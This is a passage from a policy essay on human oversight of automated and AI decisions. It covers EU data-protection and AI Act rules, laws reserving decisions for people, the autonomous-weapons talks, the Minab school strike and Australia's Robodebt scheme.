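The few words the Commission wanted to add about contracts would have changed more. The contract exception would then have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by" a machine. Suppose an online lender receives 5,000 applications a day and could hire 200 people to assess them. On a strict reading of the present law, automation is not necessary because a less intrusive method would work, so the lender must ask for explicit consent and offer a real alternative to anyone who refuses.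 With the Commission's wording, the lender's ability to hire those people would no longer count against it. Under the accompanying recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret a law, companies would still have had to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective *automated* methods, but they would not have had to consider using a human assessor.

Businesses that support the change argue that the present test is uncertain and rather artificial. They say that people can make nearly any decision slowly and at great expense, so under a strict test of necessity the contract exception would almost never apply. They add that customers often want an answer within seconds and could still ask for a person afterwards. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, says in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal weakens "one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated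 decision-making".

Businesses are right that "necessary" cannot sensibly mean "impossible for a human". But the Commission's solution makes it irrelevant whether a human decision would be better for the customer, even when the company could easily provide one. A narrower amendment could have required companies to show that using a human assessor would cause serious delay or expense.

Governments at first threw out the change, as early reports said. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, noted that changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone from the February text. A milder version returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note dated April 17, says the presidency "reinstated" an amendment to Article 22 while keeping the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the individual's right. The three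 exceptions stayed as they are in the GDPR. The point about contracts moved to the recital, which says companies need not show that only a machine could make the decision. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft from May, kept this approach in its recital.

The compromise is therefore closer to the Commission's aim than it looks. A recital cannot override an article, but courts often use recitals to interpret vague words such as "necessary", and a bank's lawyers would certainly quote this one.

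| Version | Starting point | Can a lender automate a contract decision that its staff could make? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR now | Right not to be subject to it, with exceptions | Doubtful without explicit consent |
| Commission's proposal | Permission on listed conditions | Yes, under the article itself |
| Council drafts, April and May 2026 | Right and exceptions kept | Probably, with help from the recital |
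| UK Act of 2025 | Permission with safeguards, stricter for sensitive data | Yes |

Of these versions, only the present GDPR is law in the EU so far. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the governments' ambassadors agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) covers the agreement's treatment of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The spring drafts are good evidence of the governments' thinking on automated decisions but do not establish the wording agreed in October.

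The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position before the two sides can negotiate. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, Rijo reports. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI Training, Less Data Protection"), expects Parliament's position in February. A joint draft by two parliamentary committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Commission may therefore have trouble restoring its original text.

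The outcome of the argument over "necessary for a contract" will matter more to borrowers than to benefits claimants, because public offices mostly rely on authorising laws, not contracts.

### The duty to make oversight possible

The AI Act imposes obligations before anyone has a complaint, both on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it. The duties of human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, including software that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits.

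Article 14 is addressed to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. They can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to adopt. Either way, the people assigned to oversee it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

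- **Understand and monitor it.** They need to know what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice faults and unexpected results. For the benefits software, this should include knowing which illnesses it assesses badly.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** This is a rare case of a law naming a psychological tendency. But awareness is a modest aim, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed biased advice even after a warning.
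- **Interpret the output correctly.** A caseworker who sees "0.31" must know whether it is the probability that the claimant qualifies or the probability of fraud.
- **Decide not to use it.** In any particular case they must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.
- **Stop it.** They need a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

A caseworker with all five abilities would have much of what meaningful human control requires, but the provider cannot give her the time to use them.

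For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, an extra rule bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each checker spots 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 4% of true ones. If they work independently, the chance that a false match gets past both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, compared with 0.7 for one checker, and about 92% of true matches survive (0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92). The second check protects more people from false identification, but it also means missing some suspects.

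The benefit shrinks if both checkers make the same mistakes. Two officers who trust the same machine and look at the same blurred photograph may both be fooled, and if the second always agrees with the first, the chance goes back to 0.7. "Separately" is therefore the most important word in the rule. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. A false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty, as happened in the Detroit arrest.

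### The duty to choose competent people

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, deployers must tell those people about its use.

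"Support" may be the most useful word in this article for the hurried caseworker. A regulator could reasonably conclude that someone with three minutes per file lacks the support her task requires, however good her training. But the Act sets no minimum time or maximum number of files, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A director short of money will probably interpret "necessary" differently from a claimant.

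The office does not have to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the part of the Digital Omnibus dealing with the AI Act postponed them. That part has been in force since July, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus* ("Data Omnibus"). The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes benefits decisions, and from August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports the official reason that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late. That is a fair reason to delay the paperwork, but a less persuasive one for delaying the assignment of competent staff, which an office could do without a technical standard.

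### What each law does for a refused claimant

A benefits office might wrongly refuse a woman's claim after a caseworker signs the computer's draft without reading it. She would have a good argument that the decision was solely automated, because the signature was only a token. If no law authorised the office to decide this way, the refusal was unlawful. If a law did, she can use whatever safeguards it contains.

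To use a right to human review, a person has to know how the decision about her was made. The letter she receives has a human name at the bottom, but it doesn't mention that the caseworker approved all 4,000 of the software's drafts that year. Even that figure would be little evidence of careless review if the software were nearly always right.

Suppose the caseworker had instead read the file for 15 minutes and given the software's estimate a good deal of weight. Her involvement would probably count as meaningful, and the claimant would lose the protection of Article 22 unless a court applied the reasoning in SCHUFA. The claimant would still have any ordinary right of appeal under benefits law. An office can therefore avoid Article 22 by improving its review, which is a welcome incentive, but the review only has to be good enough to pass a vague test.

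The AI Act fills part of this gap. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made it. The claimant can also complain to a regulator that the office neglected its oversight duties, but the Act gives her no right to a new decision on her claim.

The two approaches also find different mistakes. Suppose the office refuses 3,000 claims a year, 300 of them wrongly. In the cases she reviews, a reviewer again catches 30% of the errors and reverses 4% of the correct decisions. Under a right to review, suppose 20% of wrongly refused claimants and 5% of correctly refused claimants ask for a review. Under a duty of oversight, the reviewer checks every refusal before it goes out.

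| | Claimants ask for review | Reviewer checks every refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusals reviewed | 195 | 3,000 |
| Wrongful refusals corrected | 18 | 90 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 5 | 108 |
| Wrongful refusals remaining | 282 | 210 |

Review on request is more accurate than checking every refusal because claimants often know something the office doesn't, and those with a good case are more likely to ask. However, it leaves 282 people without money they should have. Checking every refusal helps five times as many wrongly refused people, but it reverses more correct refusals than wrong ones. An office that can afford both should do both, and should make it simpler to request a review so that more than one in five wrongly refused people do.

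Neither a right to human review nor a duty of oversight works if the reviewer approves everything. She may meet every requirement of the AI Act on paper, with a training certificate, an override button and the authority to use it. If claimants ask for human intervention, the organisation can have one of her colleagues sign the decision too, because the GDPR requires intervention by the organisation, not by an independent reviewer.

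The logs are the best place to look first for this problem. If they record how long she had each file open and which documents she read, a regulator could see whether she was in a position to disagree. The office could also slip 20 drafts with known errors into her ordinary work. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors would miss all 20 in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, since 0.7 to the power of 20 is about 0.0008. If she approved all of them, the office would have strong evidence that her review was not working, and it could find out whether the cause was her training, workload or manager before another claimant had to complain. Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's articles on oversight expressly require such a test.

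## Decisions that law or policy reserves for people

Article 22 and the AI Act let software make almost any decision, provided that people can step in. A stricter approach is to name decisions that software may inform but not make. For example, a legislature could let the benefits software grant claims but reserve every refusal for a caseworker. The caseworker would then be legally making the refusal, and the software's estimate would be one of the documents in the file.

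How well a rule that reserves decisions for people protects the public depends on which decisions it reserves, who must make them, and how anyone would notice a breach. Noticing a breach is usually the hard part, because the paperwork looks the same whether a person made the decision or only signed it.

### Judgments that only a judge may make

China's Supreme People's Court has one of the most categorical rules. Its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Field* (2022) bars AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output can serve only as a reference. Judges answer for their rulings, and they can decline to use the software or stop using it at any time. The rule would still apply if a machine judged better than any person, as would Weizenbaum's objection but not Licklider's division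 of work.

The same document encourages courts to use software that warns managers when a ruling departs from the usual outcome in similar cases. Such a warning can expose a corrupt or careless judge, but like a high risk score at a bail hearing, it also discourages judges from disagreeing with the machine. The warnings also can't detect breaches of the rule that reserves the decision for the judge, because a judge who copies every suggestion will never trigger one.

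Italy's rule is more exact about what it reserves. Law 132 of September 2025 leaves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and making orders. If software labelled a witness a liar and the judge accepted that without thinking, she would breach the Italian rule even if she chose the sentence herself. It is less clear that she would breach the Chinese rule, which is mainly about the ruling. The difference matters because many trials depend on whom the judge believes. But the Italian article sets no penalty and no way to check compliance, so its enforcement depends on appeals and the ordinary discipline of judges.

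So far, people have mostly discovered a judge's reliance on AI by accident. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out false quotations and other errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, in the other. The lawyers would have had no reason to question a draft with accurate quotations and sound reasoning, so better models will make this kind of discovery rarer.

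To check whether judges are making the decisions themselves, a court could keep every machine draft and compare it with the signed judgment. If a judge had changed nothing in 200 drafts, an inspector could give her the file from a case she decided last week, without the draft, and ask why she had believed one witness over another.

### Denials, therapy and acne cream

A 2024 California law, SB 1120, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may still approve requests by itself.

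The duty to consider the patient's circumstances is the most valuable part, because insurers could easily get a doctor's signature on a denial. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. An algorithm flagged treatments that did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine claims and denied nobody care, since the patients had already been treated. Cigna could have argued that this process satisfied a law requiring only that a doctor make the decision.

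A breach of the California rule should be fairly easy to find. State regulators can inspect an insurer's software, and records of how long each reviewer had a file open would reveal another case like Cigna's. Patients can also ask independent doctors to review a denial. But the law does not cover health plans that employers fund themselves, which fall under federal law. It also applies only to judgments of medical necessity, so an insurer can still let software refuse a treatment because the policy excludes it.

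Illinois went further in 2025 with a law on AI in therapy. A licensed therapist there may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. The ban on conversation goes beyond "inform but not make" because conversation is much of the treatment in therapy. A therapist who approved the plan but left the talking to a chatbot would keep little control over the treatment.

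This rule is harder to enforce than California's. The state can fine violators up to $10,000, but it must first learn of the violation, and the evidence is a private conversation that the user may be happy with. The rule is also easy to avoid. It probably doesn't cover a man who tells a general-purpose chatbot about his depression every night, as long as nobody has offered him the chatbot as therapy. The law reserves treatment for therapists even when the patient cannot afford one.

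Utah is moving in the opposite direction. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot, begun on October 5, 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has made them, and then they check a weekly sample. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the AI moves from level 5 to level 7. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

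The early stages can catch frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a harmful choice for 3% of patients, it would have about a one in twenty chance of harming none of the first 100. If it harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of harming none of the first 500 would be 0.999^500, or about 61%. The doctors would then probably move to weekly samples without having seen the problem, and a sample of 50 would have only a 5% chance of including a case.

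This is tolerable because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. People chose the list, so they still limit the harm a prescription is likely to do. The list gives less protection against a wrong diagnosis. A patient misdiagnosed with acne could use a harmless cream for months while the actual disease gets worse, and a physician checking the prescription might not notice unless she also looked at the patient's skin.

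### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It does not require a person to approve each target, and the appropriate level of judgment can vary widely between weapons. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's own policy.

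The reasoning behind the directive is mostly about technical control. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for talks at the United Nations, argues that weapons that do what commanders intend help them obey the law of war and spare civilians. This is true when a commander intends to obey the law and has the right information, but a reliable weapon will still hit the wrong building if someone gives it the wrong coordinates.

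A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Outsiders have little chance of discovering a breach, because a drone that waits for approval before it fires may look identical to one that does not. The difference can be a software setting. The directive is a policy, not a statute, so a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, but Congress has required the Pentagon to report such changes within 30 days.

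The simplest reservation concerns the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over that decision. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The statement by Biden and Xi is one sentence long, provides for no inspections and does not specify who must decide. Both sides probably gave up little by making it, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. It could still help restrain a general who proposed automatic retaliation.

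The statement still allows machines to warn of an attack, and a warning can nearly determine the decision. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could disagree with the system because he had his own reason to doubt it. A leader with ten minutes to respond and only a machine's assessment to rely on would still make the decision, but might have no such reason.

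### The 2026 weapons conference

Diplomats have spent more than ten years trying to agree on an international rule that would reserve decisions about using other weapons for people. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

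It did not agree to. The legal news service Jurist reports that the conference instead gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument". The member states will decide only after the drafting whether the text will bind anyone. The main positions differed both on how urgent new rules are and on whether the world needs them at all:

| | What it wanted | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
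| United States | Five more years of expert work on a non-binding text | Existing law already applies. Non-binding rules are quicker to adopt and update. A treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratify it. Autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians. |
| Russia | No commitment to negotiate binding rules | Existing law already applies. Talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. |
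| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, all in 2027 | The laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Binding bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest | Users cannot know exactly whom or what the weapon will strike. People must make the legal judgments. |

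*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a November 4 working paper that gives the American reasons for opposing a ban. Some of these reasons are weak. Non-binding rules are quick to update, but a government can also drop them quickly. Every treaty, including the weapons protocols that the United States has joined, creates separate rules for the countries that join it.

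The claim about civilians deserves more weight. A missile that can recognise a tank may avoid hitting the bus beside it, which an unguided shell would not. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armies today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The Red Cross would ban only those weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people. For the rest, it wants human supervision and limits on the targets, the area and the length of time. The American argument is therefore a good reply to a total ban but doesn't show what is wrong with this narrower one.

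The Red Cross's legal argument concerns the delay between launching a weapon and its strikes. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon to search a valley for six hours. She does not know which targets it will find, so she has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. This is manageable if the weapon attacks only radars in an empty desert, but much harder if it attacks soldiers, because a soldier who was a lawful target at launch may have surrendered or been wounded by the time the weapon finds him. The Red Cross concludes that people cannot delegate these judgments to a machine. This is close to the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands what the system may do.

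The Red Cross also objects on moral grounds, as the Holy See does. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly warned that the world was near "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Persuading governments that do not share this moral view will require the legal argument.

The final text resulted from the consensus rule, which lets any member state block a decision. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, follows the last night's drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate"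 and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Delegates had heard that the Russian team had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have a deadline for writing a text, but the same countries can veto its adoption as a binding protocol. A diplomat quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said the American position had hardened in the months before September, and India and Turkey also preferred something closer to guidelines.

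Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as the countries that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported or were open to a binding text, which is enough to negotiate one. But a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave two of the largest military powers free to use the weapons it banned. It might still influence them by making buyers and allies reluctant to be associated with such weapons.

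### The school in Minab

A strike in 2026 tested whether it is enough to reserve the last decision for a person. On February 28, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the dead at more than 150, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 dead. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which combines intelligence on possible targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

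The location of the strike and the heavy loss of children's lives are well established, but most of the explanation comes from unnamed US officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to journalists. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) ("Pentagon Investigators: A Series of US Errors Led to Strike on Iranian School") summarises their account in Chinese. Years earlier, American intelligence had correctly listed the site as military. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information.

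Accounts differ on how much the AI contributed. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, but his article says only that over-reliance on it contributed, along with old images, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If so, the software did more than display a bad record, but a person using that record might have made the same recommendation.

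It is also unproven that a person made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person did. He is probably right, because a Tomahawk flies to a target that someone has chosen for it, but the inquiry has not established it. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which falls short of a conviction.

If Petraeus is right, the military left the decision to a person, and the children died anyway. The officer who approved the strike would have had the authority to refuse, but would have seen a record that listed the site as military. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This does not show how long anyone spent on the school, since many teams worked at once and planners may have picked targets long before the war. But at that pace, an officer would have needed a specific reason to recheck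 a record that looked complete, and the only warning was in a database that the targeting staff did not use.

None of the weapons rules debated in Geneva would clearly have prevented this. A missile sent to a chosen building is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, and the Red Cross's paper explicitly excludes software that supports human decisions. A protocol could cover such software if states wanted it to, but they have struggled to agree even about autonomous weapons. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States acknowledged that disagreement about which weapons were under discussion had led countries to expect different things from the talks.

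A more useful rule would require a person to check the facts behind a strike as well as give the final order. Before any strike on a building, a named officer could have to confirm its present use from an image less than, say, 30 days old, without relying on the software's label. Someone who looked at a recent image of the site would have had a good chance of seeing the football pitch. The rule would slow a campaign down and would be unworkable against a missile launcher that moves every hour, but it would be workable for buildings because they don't move. It would also make a breach easy to prove, because the system could log the date of the image and when the officer opened it.

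Someone outside the chain of command would still have to see the log. The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, nearly nine months after the strike, so the families of the dead had no official account of who chose the school or what that person had seen.

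## Institutions that public control requires

Institutional oversight gives certain bodies the power to decide whether and how an organisation may use a system, which is different from having people review its outputs one at a time. A log of who opened which satellite image would help someone investigate one strike, but whether an army should use targeting software at that pace is a decision for such a body. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of what these bodies need, because its main fault was the rule that the software applied. A person applying the same rule by hand would have made the same mistakes.

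### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to claim back welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's earnings determined that fortnight's payment. But the tax office had only the totals that employers declared, often for a whole year. The software divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the Department of Human Services claimed the amount of the reduction as a debt.

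Suppose a student has no job from July to December and receives A$500 a fortnight in support. She then graduates and earns A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June. She reports her income correctly and owes nothing. The Australian tax year starts in July, so her employer declares A$26,000 for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 each. Under a simplified version of the rules, support falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400 in each of her 13 fortnights on support, a debt of A$5,200. A 10% penalty could bring it to A$5,720.

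Cases like hers were predictable. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging is especially unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not match.

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the official overview reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff used to examine about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted each person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay dates. Robodebt removed most of this work. People now had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six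 months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. It went ahead anyway, and in September 2016 began sending 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times the old rate of review. People could receive an averaged debt if they did not reply, or if they logged on and innocently confirmed that the annual total was right. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

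By the end, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021). One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money she says he did not owe.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law based support on what people actually earned each fortnight, so an average could not establish a debt. Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, and in February 2015 officials told ministers the scheme would need new legislation. Within weeks, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary.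 It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said the method of assessing income would stay the same.

None of this required AI, since averaging is simple arithmetic. The government also had technical control of the software and could stop it at any time. It paused the scheme in January 2017, then restarted it. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* recounts the Royal Commission's warning that AI could make a future failure worse because of its speed and scale, and because people would find it harder to work out what had gone wrong.

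### What could have stopped it

An institution meant to stop a bad system needs both the power to refuse it and access to the evidence against it. Cabinet could have refused the scheme but did not know about the averaging, and the lawyers who did know could only advise. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could also only recommend changes, and officials misled his office about the legal advice. In April 2017 he concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it continued for more than two years.

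The Ombudsman's case also shows that a right to ask questions is not enough. In *Operation Myrtleford*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised the proposal's development and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman and giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information. It also called for agencies to make their algorithms and business rules available to independent experts, who could have spotted the averaging without officials' cooperation.

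Internal critics need independence too, because a department can get convenient advice if it controls the career of the person who writes it. In 2017 a government lawyer wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

Staff need enough time to investigate and permission to act on what they find. The 2015 trials included a manual version in which officers handled the cases, but the rule was still to rely on the employers' totals if people did not respond, which left the officers little to decide. The Royal Commission recommended that managers consult frontline staff about new programmes and respond to their criticisms.

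People also need appeals that can change more than their own case. Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, which made it hard to start an appeal. Some people appealed anyway, and from 2017 members of the administrative tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings at a higher level, and first-level rulings were not public, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept sending letters. The Royal Commission wanted the tribunal to publish important rulings and the department to alert its senior officials to them.

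Finally, an agency has to be able to carry on without the system. The department still knew how to review files by hand, and those reviews had probably recovered most of the money that people really owed. But the government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. An agency's budget can therefore come to depend on software long before the agency loses the staff who could do the work by hand.

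### Approval before use

Each of these checks works better before thousands of letters have gone out. Green found that reviewers seldom provide the protection governments expect of them, and proposes a two-stage process. An agency would first have to justify a system in writing, and the public or its representatives would then have to approve it. Without approval, the agency could not use the system, even if a person checked its outputs.

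The agency first has to justify using an algorithm for this purpose at all. Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, are wrong even if the software is accurate. For other uses, he considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed open and rigorous tests, with a higher standard when mistakes do more harm.

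| | Little need for judgment | Great need for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

In the benefits office, adding up a claimant's payslips belongs in the bottom left, and deciding whether she is too ill to work belongs on the right. Robodebt belongs in the top left. Calculating a debt takes little judgment once someone has the right figures, but the department used the wrong ones.

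If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the software. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the software, for example by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group. When he wrote, none of the policies he had studied required agencies to test people and algorithms together before using a system.

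Green offers two models for the second stage. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. They publish a report on its purpose and effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting before it votes. American federal agencies already publish proposed regulations, invite comments and explain how they have responded. Green would extend this process to algorithms. The council's vote is the stronger check, because a federal agency can approve its own plan despite public objections.

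Even if the officials who misled Cabinet had also written a misleading justification for Robodebt, they could not easily have hidden the averaging from everyone who read it. In December 2016, about three months after the full launch, Australia's main association of community welfare groups wrote to the minister explaining why averaging produced false debts. It could have sent much the same letter in 2015 if the department had consulted it.

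Approval gives less protection to people whom most voters dislike. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and a majority might have knowingly voted for a harsh scheme. Green's process would then have made the harshness public without preventing it, so courts and a legal right to appeal are still necessary.

### Safeguards that rise with the stakes

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to answer a questionnaire about each automated decision system and publish the result, which places the system at one of four levels of impact. As the directive stood in 2021, software could make decisions by itself at the two lower levels, where effects are minor or moderate and usually reversible. At the two higher levels, where effects are serious and hard to reverse, people had to take part at specified points and make the final decision.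 Systems at the highest level also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

This is more practical than a council vote on every spam filter. But the department that wants the software fills in the questionnaire, and it has a reason to understate the harm. Robodebt's debts did serious and irreversible harm to people who went hungry or lost a relative, yet someone defending the scheme could have called the harm moderate and reversible because the government can always refund money. An outside body should therefore be able to raise a system's level, and the people affected by the system should have a say in which harms count as serious.

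The directive also relies on human decisions where mistakes matter most, although Green's evidence suggests that reviewers often miss mistakes. It would be better to use the level of impact to decide how much testing a system needs, and to require human involvement only in forms that have passed those tests.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, groups 15 safeguards into three layers. The team that builds a system keeps audit trails and tests for bias. Their organisation reports failures and near misses, runs internal review boards and has leaders committed to safety. At the industry level, external auditors, insurers, civil society groups, professional bodies and government regulators provide independent oversight.

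The near-miss reports are a valuable addition to Green's proposal, because a system can pass every test and start to fail a year later. If five caseworkers reported mistaken refusals that they had almost missed, managers could look for a fault before it affected a claimant. But Shneiderman lists government as only one of five outside checks. Public control requires a separate layer for government, because auditors can criticise a system and insurers can charge more to cover it, but only a government can forbid everyone to use it.

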